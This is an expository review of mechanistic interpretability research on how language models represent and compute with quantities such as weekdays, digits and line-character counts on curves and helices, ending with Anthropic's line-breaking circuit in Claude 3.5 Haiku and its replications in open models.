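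At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, a circle fitted in the dictionary's plane did nearly as well as one fitted directly to the activations. Engels and colleagues subtracted the new answer's score from the old answer's, so lower is better. The dictionary's circle gave −2.01 and the other gave −2.58. When they reused both circles at layer 6, the dictionary's gave −2.32 and the other about 0.03. This matters for discoverability because the clustering had found the plane without a list of weekdays.

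To test the geometry further, the experimenters placed the representation at points all over the plane, inside and outside the circle, and recorded which day Mistral 7B answered. They concluded that the model uses the angle to determine the day. They also found that the representations of phrases such as "very late on Monday" were shifted towards the next day, much as Olah's "midnight on Tuesday" test would require. But they measured this shift at layer 30, long after the layers where moving the day's representation changed the answer, so the result is weak evidence on whether the arithmetic uses intermediate points.

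These results are good evidence that the plane encodes the day and that the model reads it from there. They are weaker evidence that the circle is the unit of computation, because a lookup table with one detector per day would also depend on the angle. For months, later work also found that the model does the arithmetic through a general addition module rather than on the month circle. Goodfire's *Neural Geometry* (2026) describes this module as working on circular representations of numbers.

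### Two meanings of "linear"

Anthropic published Olah's response, "What is a Linear Representation? What is a Multidimensional Feature?", in July 2024. Olah attributed part of the confusion to *Toy Models of Superposition*, which had conflated two claims in its definition of a linear representation. The first is that each feature is one-dimensional. The second is that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense, meaning that they add together and that scaling one changes only its intensity.

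Either claim can hold without the other. The weekday circle takes up two dimensions, but a model can still add it to other features and make it stronger or weaker. If a model instead stored all seven days along a single direction, with Monday as a short vector and Sunday as a long one, the representation would be one-dimensional, but doubling the vector would change the day instead of strengthening it.

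Olah thought the mathematical property was much the more important of the two. If it failed, researchers would have to rethink basic questions such as how to interpret weights. For example, an edge in an attribution graph can credit one feature with a definite contribution only because a linear map applied to a sum of features gives the sum of its effects on each. This doesn't require features to be one-dimensional, but using a single number for each node does. Olah expected most methods to adapt with little change, but that was eight months before Ameisen and colleagues built their graphs with a single number for each node.

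Mathematical linearity also limits which shapes a manifold can have. Points with different meanings must lie at different angles, because moving towards the origin can only weaken the feature. The manifold should also be nearly at right angles to other features, although Olah notes that this is sufficient but not strictly necessary. The cone that Engels and colleagues found fits the first requirement well, because weekdays lie at different angles and intensity is the distance from the tip.

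Engels and colleagues accepted the distinction. Their final version divides the linear representation hypothesis into the same two parts and disputes only the claim about dimension. They describe their circles as linear because they lie in a small flat subspace, and as non-linear because this subspace isn't a line. After that, the two sides no longer disagreed about the basic facts. Olah could treat the circle as a continuous family of one-dimensional features, while Engels and colleagues asked whether individual dictionary features are the right things to intervene on. The definition of irreducibility doesn't settle this question, because it shows that a circle isn't made of a few independent parts, and Olah's one-dimensional features were never meant to be independent.

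### What a larger unit would still miss

Smith's doubts in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* concern more than the number of dimensions. The strong hypothesis assumes that everything a model knows is explicitly represented in its activations. Smith borrows a reply from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. If a chess program chooses a move by consulting an internal picture of the board, some process still has to use that picture to choose. Adding another representation raises the same question again, so the explanation must eventually end in machinery that behaves correctly without consulting a further representation. AlphaZero, a chess program that searches ahead, may prefer one move to another because of what a long search found, and no component needs to store the reason. The objection also applies to manifolds, because a curve represents its variable as explicitly as a line does.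 Smith remarked that Olah's broader definition of linearity made little difference to most of the argument.

Smith also thought that a feature's meaning depends on how the model uses it. In small Pythia models doing a grammar task, Smith saw dictionary features that marked nouns as singular or plural, although the texts that activated them most strongly suggested a narrower meaning. Other variables, such as a counter in an internal loop, might correspond to nothing in the input or output. If so, a plan to make a model safe by listing all its features and checking each one rests on an assumption that is probably false.

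In the comments, one reader asked how anyone could tell whether the strong hypothesis is false or is true but involves features humans can't interpret. Smith answered that a structure that clearly has a function but doesn't fit a description in terms of separate directions would count against the hypothesis, and cited the circles as evidence that the one-dimensional version is incomplete. Smith conceded that a defender could always loosen the definition of a feature. Olah's continuous family of features does rule out some shapes, though it may look like such a loosening.

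Another reader asked whether MLP layers weren't already an obvious counterexample, since they are nonlinear. Smith agreed that this was the most straightforward reading, and said work on superposition had encouraged people to see MLPs as approximately manipulating directions and to treat the rest as noise.

A third suggestion was more useful for deciding between units. The reader expected single directions where a model both combines a variable with others and makes a decision about it, because a flat decision boundary has one direction perpendicular to it. Where the model combines variables without making a decision, larger subspaces would be enough. On this view, the right unit depends on the task. Detecting the weekend calls for a direction, while adding two days may not. Smith thought this was an empirical question.

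### Curve detectors in a vision model

Researchers had found a similar pattern earlier in the image classifier InceptionV1. *Curve Detectors* describes ten neurons in one layer that respond to curved lines. Each neuron responds most strongly to one orientation and less as the curve turns away from it. Together the neurons tile all orientations, so the strongest response shifts from one neuron to the next as a curve rotates.

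Liv Gorton, an independent researcher, trained sparse autoencoders on the same network in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024). Some of the dictionary features closely matched the known neurons, and others covered orientations that no neuron did. One would expect this if orientation is continuous and the number of detectors depends partly on how they are counted. Gorton went on to report evidence that the curve detectors form a manifold. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) later reinterpreted both the neurons and the dictionary features as a fractured view of a single manifold.

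A follow-up paper, *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024), recovers such families automatically. A group crosscoder reads the activations for one image and predicts the activations for 16 rotations of that image and their mirror images, so it records how each feature changes as the image rotates. Curve features matched themselves only after a full turn, whereas a feature for straight lines matched itself after half a turn. The method also sorted features into families more cleanly than an ordinary autoencoder did. It needs no labels for individual curves, but Gorton had to know that rotation was the transformation to try, and most variables in text have no equally obvious candidate.

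### Digits on circles

Models can do much more with numbers than with weekdays, so numbers gave researchers a richer test. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, started from the mistakes models make. For 132 + 238 + 324 + 139, which equals 833, a wrong answer is more likely to be 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. When Llama 3 8B added between four and eight numbers, about 80 per cent of its wrong answers had only one incorrect digit, often not the last. If the model stored a number as a slightly noisy quantity, most of its wrong answers should be close to the correct one.

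They then fitted a separate circle for each digit, with ten equally spaced positions. On held-out numbers, these circles recovered all the digits correctly 91 per cent of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92 per cent in Mistral 7B. Other bases did far worse, the best being base 5, and a single circle for the whole value succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time.

To test whether Llama 3 8B uses the circles, Levy and Geva gave it prompts like "375 + 0 =" and moved one digit half a turn round its circle. This should add 5 to the digit, modulo 10, so moving the 7 should turn 375 into 325. The model produced the exact intended number in 10 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. An intervention along a straight line produced the exact number less than 1 per cent of the time. The circles clearly affect the answer, but the success rate is low enough that the model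 may also hold other copies of the number, as Levy and Geva acknowledge.

### Adding numbers like a clock

A circle for digits still doesn't explain addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tried to follow the whole computation in three models with between 6 and 8 billion parameters. They describe a number a by nine coordinates, one for its size and two for each of four circles:

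B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)] for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

A linear map takes these coordinates into the model's activation space. With only one circle, the result would be an ordinary helix, which rises as it turns, so they call the general shape a helix too.

On this account, models add numbers the way one adds times on a clock face. To add 36 and 59 on the circle with period 10, the model adds their angles, 216 and 324 degrees. The sum is 540 degrees, equivalent to 180, which is the position of numbers ending in 5. On the circle with period 100, the angles are 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, and they add up to 342, the position of 95. Neighbouring answers on that circle are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error could turn 95 into 94 or 96. On the circle with period 10 they are 36 degrees apart, so a small error is much less likely to change the last digit.

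Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix in GPT-J by giving the model a problem with the wrong first number, inserting the helix's version of the right one, and measuring how far the score of the right answer rose. They compared this with inserting the real activation vector, or its leading principal components:

| Task | Real vector | Principal components | Helix |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 |
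| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| x − a = 0, find x | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 |

For addition and subtraction, the helix did better than the principal components, which are fitted to the data without assumptions about numbers. A helix fitted to numbers in scrambled order had no such effect. But the original helix did worse than the principal components on three of the six tasks, including one that only requires the model to repeat a number. So the helix describes well what GPT-J uses for addition, but it doesn't fully describe how the model represents numbers.

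They also found that attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for a and b to the last token. MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Twenty of the model's 448 heads account for about 84 per cent of the heads' combined effect. The inputs to the most important 1 per cent of MLP neurons vary periodically with a, b and a + b, and replacing those inputs with fitted waves preserved roughly 75 per cent of the performance.

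The missing piece is how the MLPs combine two helices into a third. Moving a weekday forward by a fixed two days is a rotation, which a linear map can do. When both numbers vary, the rotation itself depends on one of them:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

A linear map can't compute the products on the right side of the identity, so the neurons' nonlinearity has to compute or approximate them. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspected that the model uses this identity but couldn't isolate the computation. Caution is warranted because some small transformers trained on modular addition arrange numbers on circles but add them by a different method, known as the "Pizza" algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues, who studied the same three language models, attributed arithmetic to a collection of heuristics in individual neurons. A neuron whose input peaks whenever a + b ends in 5 could be part of a computation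 on circles or one of these heuristics.

The lookup-table features in attribution graphs may therefore still help explain addition, even if the model uses trigonometry. Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for 36 + 59 has a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, and this feature could be part of the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate. The helix describes the inputs and outputs more briefly than a list of such features, but the 2025 account of it didn't describe the computation between them.

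### Distance along a curve

Mendel had asked what the arrangement of features means. Modell and colleagues offered an answer in May 2025, which treats a feature as a set of values with a distance between them, such as the number of days between two dates. To their assumption that each value has its own direction, they add that for close values the cosine similarity depends only on the distance d between them:

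cosine similarity = g(d²), where g falls as d grows from zero

The squared gap between two vectors of length one is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. When d is small, the gap is therefore about √(−2g′(0)) × d, a constant multiple of the distance between the values. Adding up many small steps gives their theorem that the length of any path along the manifold is that constant times the length of the corresponding path through the feature's values.

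An analyst has to measure distance along the curve. On the weekday circle introduced earlier, Monday and Thursday are 1.95 apart in a straight line and 2.69 apart along the circle, and only the distance along the circle is proportional to the three days between them. Cosine similarity still carries the information, but the analyst has to add up short distances to get long ones.

For the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2, position along the curve matched the true order almost perfectly, with a rank correlation above 0.99. Recent years were further apart than earlier ones, so distances along the curve did not match the number of years between dates. Modell and colleagues then tried a logarithmic scale, log(2019 − year), which counts back from the year of GPT-2's release. On that scale the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901, and the correlation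 with distance along the curve was 0.99. They chose this scale after the linear one had failed, so the close fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been. In text embeddings from OpenAI, dates of the year gave a correlation of 0.97 on an ordinary circular scale, while colours fitted less well.

If the theory is right, the angles between dictionary features on a manifold are part of what the model represents, so a list of features alone is incomplete. But these tests concern only representation, and researchers must propose a distance before running them, which would be hard for a variable like emotion. Modell and colleagues also conjectured that sparse autoencoders learn features that trace out a manifold, and that this explains much of "feature splitting", in which a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several narrower ones.

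## October 2025: how Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters to break a line

By mid-2025 researchers had found several curves in language models, but their accounts of how the models use them had gaps. In October 2025 Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described, with far fewer gaps, the circuit that determines when Claude 3.5 Haiku starts a new line. They described most of its steps twice, once as interactions between dictionary features and once as geometry.

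### Will the next word fit?

Much of the text that language models learn from, such as source code, email archives and court rulings, has lines of limited width. To predict the next token in such text, a model has to determine whether the next word still fits on the line. A person can see this at a glance, but a model receives only a list of token numbers, with no character counts and no marker for the right margin.

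The main example is a passage wrapped at 50 characters, whose unfinished last line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42 characters. The next word should be "aluminum", which with a space would bring the line to 51, so Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts a newline. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the model predicts the next word, "tin", because the line would reach only 46 characters.

The prompt does not include the 50-character limit, so the model has to infer it from earlier lines. Suppose a line of 47 characters ends just before a six-letter word. The limit must be at least 47, because the line fit, and below 54, because adding a space and that word would have exceeded it.

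To test the model systematically, Gurnee and colleagues removed the newlines from varied prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of 5. At every width, the model predicted newlines in the right places with high probability by the third line. Models do this task well and often encounter it in training, which Gurnee and colleagues think is one reason the mechanism is so clean.

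The researchers first tried to find the mechanism by training probes (simple classifiers or regressions that predict a quantity from activations) and by swapping activations between prompts. This went badly because they didn't know that the model represents the line's current length separately from its maximum width, and they didn't expect it to store the width only on newline tokens. Some of their probes tried to predict a blend of quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly.

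In an attribution graph for the "aluminum" prompt, features for the width of the previous line and for the position in the current one fed into features for the distance from the limit. These combined with features for the planned next word to activate features that predict a newline. Query-key attributions for an important attention head then highlighted one pair of features: "the previous line was 40–60 characters long" on the newline and "the current count is 35–50" on the current token. Several such counting features were often active together at different strengths, which made the researchers suspect that the features were pieces of a curve.

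The graph alone wasn't enough to show what each feature did. The dictionary had dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to newlines, and reading the texts that activated them didn't make the differences clear. The researchers understood the features' roles only when they plotted each feature's activation against known character counts in the synthetic text.

### A curve in six dimensions

The character count at a token is the number of characters since the last newline, including the token itself. Gurnee and colleagues averaged every dictionary feature's activation at each count and found ten features whose activation rises and falls smoothly as the line gets longer. One is active from roughly 35 to 55 characters, and the next from roughly 45 to 65. Usually two are active at once. Features for higher counts cover wider ranges, and neurons in animal brains that respond to quantities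 tend to follow the same pattern.

To find the shape underlying the features, the researchers averaged the residual stream after layer 2 at each character count from 1 to 150. The 150 mean vectors lie on a curve, and six principal components capture 95 per cent of the variance between them. The curve looks like a helix in the first three components and twists in a more complicated way in the next three. The ten features reproduce the curve closely, with slight kinks near each feature's direction. Dictionaries of other sizes produced similar features.

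Probe accuracy alone doesn't show that the model needs the extra dimensions of a curve to represent the character count. A linear probe, which reads the count off a single direction, has an R² of 0.985 after layer 1 (an R² of 1 would be perfect prediction). For counts spread evenly between 1 and 150, this would mean a typical error of about 5 characters. A more flexible probe, with a separate output for each of the 150 counts, also has a typical error of 5.

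Two experiments showed that the six-dimensional subspace as a whole affects the model's behaviour. In one, Gurnee and colleagues set the leading components to zero at a single early layer. The model became much worse at predicting newlines but hardly worse at predicting anything else. As a baseline, they removed the same number of random dimensions. A subspace found in this way might also carry unrelated information in superposition, but they thought this less likely here because the count is active on nearly every token.

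The other experiment changed the count the model had computed. If μ_c is the mean vector at count c and a is the activation vector in the "aluminum" prompt, the researchers replaced a with

a − μ₄₂ + μ_c

for many values of c. They did this in three adjacent early layers and at the last two tokens, with the second-to-last token always set 6 characters lower than the last. Changing only the six-dimensional part was enough to change whether the model broke the line. This is good evidence that the model reads the count from this subspace. It is weaker evidence about the curve, because every vector that the researchers inserted was the average for a real count, and they didn't test points away from the curve.

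### Why one dimension is not enough

Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why a model would spread a count over several dimensions. The first is resolution. If the counts lay along a single direction at equal intervals, the vector for 150 would have to be 150 times as long as the vector for 1, or the intervals would be so small that noise would blur neighbouring counts. Long vectors are a problem in a transformer, partly because each layer normalises the stream before reading it, which removes differences in overall length. On a curve, all the vectors can have about the same length and still be well separated.

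The other reason is that an attention head has to compare the count i with the width w to detect that a line is nearly full. If both were single numbers, the inner product in the head's attention score would multiply them. A line with 60 of 100 characters would then score 6,000, while a line with 45 of 50 would score only 2,250, although it is much closer to its limit. If the numbers are instead represented as positions on a circle, a head can rotate one position and take its inner product with the other, which is largest when the two line up.

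Comparing the count i with the width w doesn't require a curve if the residual stream also contains a constant direction. A head can then compute i − w by pairing the count with the constant and the constant with the width. But the head would still have to detect a difference of a few characters on a scale that runs to 150, so resolution is probably a stronger reason for the curve than comparison.

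### Why the curve ripples

On a plain circle, neighbouring counts would be almost indistinguishable. Ideally, each count's vector would be similar to those of its close neighbours and at right angles to all the rest. The model can't achieve this exactly in six dimensions, as it easily could in 150, so it has to approximate it.

Gurnee and colleagues illustrate the best approximation with a toy model in which the counts go round a closed loop. For such a loop, the components that preserve most of the desired similarity are waves, beginning with the slowest. Keeping five dimensions means keeping a constant, one wave that goes round once and one that goes round twice. If the desired peak of similarity is very narrow, all of these have about the same weight, and the vector for a count at angle θ is

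v(θ) = (1, √2 cos θ, √2 sin θ, √2 cos 2θ, √2 sin 2θ) / √5

Every such vector has length one, and the cosine similarity of two vectors separated by an angle Δ is

(1 + 2 cos Δ + 2 cos 2Δ) / 5

The similarity between two points on the loop falls from 1 to zero when they are 72 degrees apart, reaches about −0.25 near 108 degrees, returns to zero at 144 and rises to 0.2 when they are on opposite sides. This rebound is called ringing, by analogy with the oscillations that appear when a sharp pulse is built from too few waves. The faster wave also makes the curve itself ripple as it goes round.

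The same pattern appears in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Among the mean vectors, the probes and the dictionary features alike, those whose counts are far apart have negative similarity, and those whose counts are even further apart have positive similarity again. The curve is open at the ends and stretches out at higher counts, so waves aren't quite the best description of it, but they explain at most 10 per cent less of its variance than the same number of principal components.

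A small simulation produced ripples even though its rules included no waves. It placed 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled the rest. The points settled into a rippled loop whose similarities showed two rings. In three dimensions, they formed a curve like the seam of a baseball, which other researchers had found for colours, dates and years. Narrowing the zone of attraction made the curve bend more and the rings stronger. The same relationship appears in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the probes for each count become more sharply tuned between layers 0 and 3 while the rings grow.

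These results explain why representing this pattern of similarity in a low-dimensional space would produce ripples, but they don't show that the ripples are useful in themselves. In terms of dictionary features, the ringing is interference between features that share too few dimensions.

### Twisting one curve onto another

The model stores the line's width on the newline tokens, where another family of features covers another curve. A few attention heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, compare this width with the character count at the current token.

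The researchers compared the probe direction for each character count with the probe direction for each line width. In the residual stream, each count aligned best with the equal width, but the cosine similarity was only about 0.25. They then applied the head's query matrix to the counts and its key matrix to the widths, as the head does when it computes attention scores. The similarity rose to almost 1, and each count aligned best with a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends strongly to the newline when the line is just short of full. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such structure.

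The toy curve shows how a single matrix can do this at every width. Let 150 counts go round the loop, with 2.4 degrees between neighbours. To slide every count forward by 5, the head rotates the slow wave's plane by 12 degrees and the fast wave's plane by 24. This is one fixed linear map, and it takes 20 to 25 just as it takes 95 to 100. Most curves that bend this much have no such map, so the regularity of the ripples matters here. For a line 100 characters wide, the match between the shifted count and the width would be:

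| Current count | Plain circle | Five-dimensional curve |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 80 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| 65 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| 50 | −0.31 | −0.25 |
| 35 | −0.81 | 0.00 |
| 20 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

The richer curve marks the end of the line more sharply but adds a small false match at 20. The softmax in the attention head makes this match mostly harmless. If the head multiplied these scores by 10, the exponential for a score of 1.00 would be about 3,000 times that for 0.20.

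One boundary head isn't enough to measure the remaining space. For example, one head (head 0) gives nearly the same output with 5 characters left as with 17. The model has sets of about three boundary heads in several layers, each with a different offset. Within one set, head 0's output changes most when there are 0 to 10 or 15 to 20 characters left, head 1's when there are 10 to 20, and head 2's when there are 5 to 15. Each head's output lies almost on a line, but the sum of their outputs traces a curve in two dimensions on which the remaining distances are evenly spaced. Two components capture 92 per cent of the sum's variance.

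After finding the first boundary head, Gurnee and colleagues used the geometry to predict that there would have to be others, and then found them. They made this prediction because a head copies its inputs through a linear map, so it cannot add much curvature that the inputs lack.

They repeated their earlier experiments on the two-dimensional curve for characters remaining. Removing the curve's plane again mainly damaged newline prediction. In the "aluminum" prompt, where the space, word and full stop take up ten characters, replacing the average for the true distance with the average for another distance raised or lowered the probability of a newline.

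### From distance to decision

The boundary heads' output doesn't depend on the next word. About a third of the way through the model, boundary features become active near the end of any line. Later layers combine this signal with the length of the word the model is about to write.

The most influential feature in the attribution graph activates when the next word would overrun the line. Gurnee and colleagues call such features break predictors. This one's two largest inputs are a boundary feature and a feature for saying "aluminum". Other features, called break suppressors, activate when the next word only just fits, and they make a newline less likely. Some break predictors also lower the probability of all long tokens, which makes sense because if the model is wrong about the newline, whatever comes next must still be short enough to fit.

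The researchers averaged activations about 90 per cent of the way through the model, once for each number of characters remaining and once for each length of the next token, from 1 to 15. The two sets of averages lie on gently curved lines in nearly perpendicular subspaces. Adding one vector from each set gives a point whose position encodes both numbers. A plane separates all the points where the token fits in the remaining space from those where it is too long.

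On real text, this plane separated newlines from other tokens with an AUC of 0.91, which means it ranks a random place where the line should break above a random place where it should not 91 per cent of the time. Some of the errors come from reducing the decision to three dimensions, and some come from the model's wrong guesses about the next word.

At this point a single direction, the one perpendicular to the plane, is enough. The circuit therefore contains one step that is easiest to describe as sliding a curve and another that is easiest to describe as reading off a direction. This fits the suggestion, from the earlier debate over the strong feature hypothesis, that single directions should appear where a model makes a decision.

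The decision to break the line appears to depend on the most likely next word. A more general mechanism would check whether each possible next word fits on the line and, if it doesn't, transfer its probability to the newline. Gurnee and colleagues looked for this mechanism by comparing the model's predictions at the end of a line with its predictions for the same text without newlines. The probabilities differed too much for the model to be using it.

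### How attention heads build the count

The remaining step, the count itself, was the most complicated part of the circuit. The model starts with some information about length, because the initial vectors for tokens of 1 to 14 characters lie roughly on a circle with an extra oscillation. Adding up these lengths is hard because an attention head's weights sum to one, so the head can average over tokens but cannot directly compute a total.

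The heads get round this by using the newline as a marker. Soon after a line begins, a counting head attends only to the last newline. After a certain number of tokens, s, it begins to spread its attention over recent tokens, up to a maximum of r. How much attention still goes to the newline therefore shows roughly how far into the line the model is. Tokens are about 4 characters long, so the head's output pushes the estimate towards

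- about 4s characters while it attends to the newline;
- about 4(s + r) characters once it no longer attends to the newline at all.

It then raises the estimate if the recent tokens are longer than average and lowers it if they are shorter. One head in layer 0 attends to the newline for about 4 tokens and then to as many as 8 recent tokens. By this rule, its two estimates would be about 16 and 48 characters.

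Such a head can only move its output roughly along a straight line, so it counts crudely on its own. Other heads switch at different points, and the sum of their outputs forms a curve. Five heads in layer 0 predict the count with an R² of 0.93. Heads in layer 1 repeat the operation but can also use layer 0's estimate, and eleven heads across the two layers reach an R² of 0.97. Gurnee and colleagues left the MLPs out of this analysis because attention affected the count about four times as much. This simplification is reasonable, but it leaves the account of how the curve arises incomplete.

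No single head produces the whole curve in this step. Each contributes a different stretch or bend, which is a reason not to treat the curve as a single part with a single cause. The researchers found the counting rule by analysing where each head attends and what it copies, and a description of the finished curve alone would not have revealed it.

### A visual illusion made of text

If the counting heads depend on finding the last newline, attending to something else should disrupt the count. Gurnee and colleagues searched ordinary text for other things these heads attend to and found the string "@@". It is a delimiter in diffs, which record changes to a file, and restarting the count there can make sense.

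The researchers inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the line's length. Heads that had attended from one newline to the previous one now also attended to "@@", and the insertion disrupted the model's prediction of a newline. The effect also appeared when the model was explicitly asked to compare the lengths of two pieces of text, regardless of the order of the options.

To check whether any odd string would have this effect, they tested 180 two-character sequences. Most lowered the probability of a newline only moderately from 0.79, and a newline usually remained the top prediction. The few that lowered it sharply mostly looked like code or delimiters, such as ">>", "}}" and "||". Sequences that disrupted the heads' attention more tended to lower the probability more.

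This is a good test of the newline's role in attention because the researchers derived the illusion from the mechanism and then checked the behaviour. However, a description in terms of discrete features would predict the same illusion, so the result doesn't favour the geometric account.

### What the account leaves out

The largest gap in the explanation is how the model determines the line width. It appears to measure each earlier line with a similar counting method, using a partly different set of heads, but Gurnee and colleagues don't know how it combines the measurements. It might take the longest line so far, or average the last several lines and give more weight to recent ones. These two methods would lead to different behaviour after one unusually short line, but the researchers didn't study documents whose line width changes.

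They also didn't explain how the model handles a next word made of several tokens. The decision depends on the length of the whole word, but their analysis used the length of the next token, and they say there must be further complexity they couldn't see. They didn't work out how the model handles uncertainty in its count, several plausible next words of different lengths, or special cases such as footnotes and links, whose characters may not appear on the printed line. For the steps that involve meaning, including how the model comes to expect "aluminum", they relied on features alone.

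### Looking for the curve in open models

Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights aren't public, so other researchers looked for the same structure in models with public weights. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (February 2026), Sinii and Balagansky wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and tested several model families. Gemma 2 models put a newline in the right place 71 to 78 per cent of the time, but GPT-2 models did so only 12 to 20 per cent of the time. Pythia-410m reached 63.8 per cent, more than three times the score of the much larger GPT-2-XL, which suggests that training data matters more than size.

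In each of seven models, they found the layer where a linear probe best predicts the count. They then measured the share of the variance between that layer's mean vectors that three principal components capture.

| Model | Best layer | R² of the probe | Variance in three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% |
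| Pythia-160m | 3 | 0.744 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 0.491 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% |

The models with strong signals have smooth, ordered curves, and in Llama and Gemma 2 individual dictionary features again cover limited ranges of the count. But the signal peaks later than in Claude 3.5 Haiku and fits into three dimensions instead of six. A model can also represent the count without placing newlines accurately. The probe for Pythia-160m is slightly better than the one for Pythia-410m, but Pythia-160m places only 36.1 per cent of newlines correctly.

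Part of the difference from Claude may come from the design of the experiment. When every line is 150 characters wide, the number of characters remaining is always 150 minus the number so far, so the curves in these models could represent either quantity or a mixture of both. The 28 line widths used with Claude 3.5 Haiku make it possible to separate the two.

Sinii and Balagansky describe their probe results as correlational. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) added interventions on Llama-3.1-8B. They also found the strongest signal at layer 5, with 96.8 per cent of the variance in three components. Removing those components raised the average error in placing a newline from 7.6 to 22.5 characters at a width of 150, while removing three random dimensions had no effect.

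They then asked whether a cleaner curve would make the model better at the task. They trained a small set of added weights to move the mean vector for each count towards a perfect helix, without ever rewarding correct newlines. Averaged over all widths up to 300, the results were:

| Method | Average error (characters) |
|---|---|
| Original model | 13.5 |
| Original model with the trained model's helix coordinates inserted | 12.9 |
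| Training on a single direction for the count | 7.9 |
| Training on the helix | 7.3 |
| Ordinary training on the text | 4.6 |

Training on the helix nearly halved the error, but training on a single direction did almost as well. Inserting the cleaned-up coordinates into the original model barely helped, so the training must have improved the model in other ways too. These results are stronger evidence that the count matters than that its helical shape does.

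The helix in these models may not be truly periodic. Todd and colleagues estimated that it completes one turn in about 155 characters, and Sinii and Balagansky got nearly the same figure for Llama, Qwen and Gemma 2. Both groups fitted the helix to lines of 150 characters, so the period may mainly reflect the range of counts they analysed. When Todd and colleagues extended the range to 300, the curve didn't make a second turn in those three dimensions, and the share of variance that an ideal helix explained in the original model fell from 0.69 to 0.18.

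None of this work looked for the twist, which is the most distinctive part of the mechanism. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) found something very similar in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They began with requests such as one for a ten-word sentence ending in "telescope" and identified three heads in layer 18 whose combined output grows as the sentence approaches its required length. Like the boundary heads, each is most active at a different stage.

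The same heads also work when the prompt doesn't state a length. If a prompt contains two random strings of equal length, the model predicts that a third will end at the same point, and it stores that length on the closing delimiters of the earlier strings. Dunefsky and colleagues took prompts with strings of 30, 40 or 50 characters and replaced the activations at those delimiters with activations from prompts with strings of 10 to 24 characters. The model then ended the third string close to the shorter length.

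Inside these heads, the stored lengths lie on one curve and the current positions on another. In two of the three heads, each position lines up best with the equal length, and the similarities show the same ringing as in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The third head's alignment is skewed, so early positions match longer lengths. The heads are also active near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences, cryptographic hashes and table cells, so the mechanism isn't specific to line breaks. Two of the three researchers had worked on the Claude study, so this isn't a fully independent replication. Their intervention shows where the model keeps the length, but the evidence for the two aligned curves comes from measuring similarities.

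## October 2025: are the feature description and the geometric description equivalent?

Gurnee and colleagues described most of the line-breaking circuit in two ways, as interacting features and as the transformation of a curve. They argue that both descriptions are true of the same process, and they call this duality. Olah's 2024 note for Anthropic had already suggested that a manifold amounts to a continuous collection of one-dimensional features, but that claim was about representations, and Gurnee and colleagues extend it to computation. If the duality holds in general, the discovery of manifolds doesn't make feature graphs false, and the dispute over the unit of analysis is about which of two true descriptions to prefer.

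### Two descriptions of one count

In the feature description, the character count is a set of ten feature activations. Gurnee and colleagues write that these describe the representation completely, apart from the dictionary's reconstruction error. To describe how a boundary head compares the count with the line width, an analyst also uses the head's matrices to calculate a weight for every pair of count and width features. In the geometric description, the count is a position on a curve, and the head twists one curve onto another.

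They also used the six-dimensional subspace, which was best for interventions, and a set of 150 probes, one for each count, which was best for analysing the attention heads' matrices. They treat all four descriptions as views of the same object and switch between them as convenient, so they don't present the manifold as the one correct unit.

Their complaint about features is the complexity tax. They consider it an achievement that an automated method can find any true and understandable description of a computation, but they don't want analysts to stop there. Finding the curve reduced the tax for line breaking. They expect other cases to need other tools, such as hierarchies of features or large-scale patterns in the weights. The tax is therefore a reason to think that a list of features can leave something out, but it only sometimes supports using manifolds.

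### What the features contributed

The project's history favours features, at least as a means of discovery. The researchers first tried probes and activation swaps, partly to test whether they needed features at all. That attempt failed, and they think they probably couldn't have understood the mechanism so clearly without features. This is one team's experience, though. A few months later, other researchers used probes to find similar curves in open models, but by then they knew what to look for.

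The features weren't self-explanatory either. One family is active after a line that ended early and tracks how many characters were left on it. This helps the model predict the next word, which must have been too long to fit. Someone skimming the texts that activate these features would probably just label them "newline". As with the counting features, their role became clear only in plots against known quantities, so in practice the feature description also depended on knowing the variable.

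The case supports duality for the counting steps but doesn't test it for the steps that involve meaning, because the researchers had only a feature description of those.

Olah's note left open whether some set of one-dimensional features is a particularly natural way to divide up a manifold. The agreement between dictionaries of different sizes suggests that such a set exists for the character count. Gurnee and colleagues think that the start of the line, where the count is near zero, anchors the tiling. A closed circle has no starting point, so the result may not carry over to circles.

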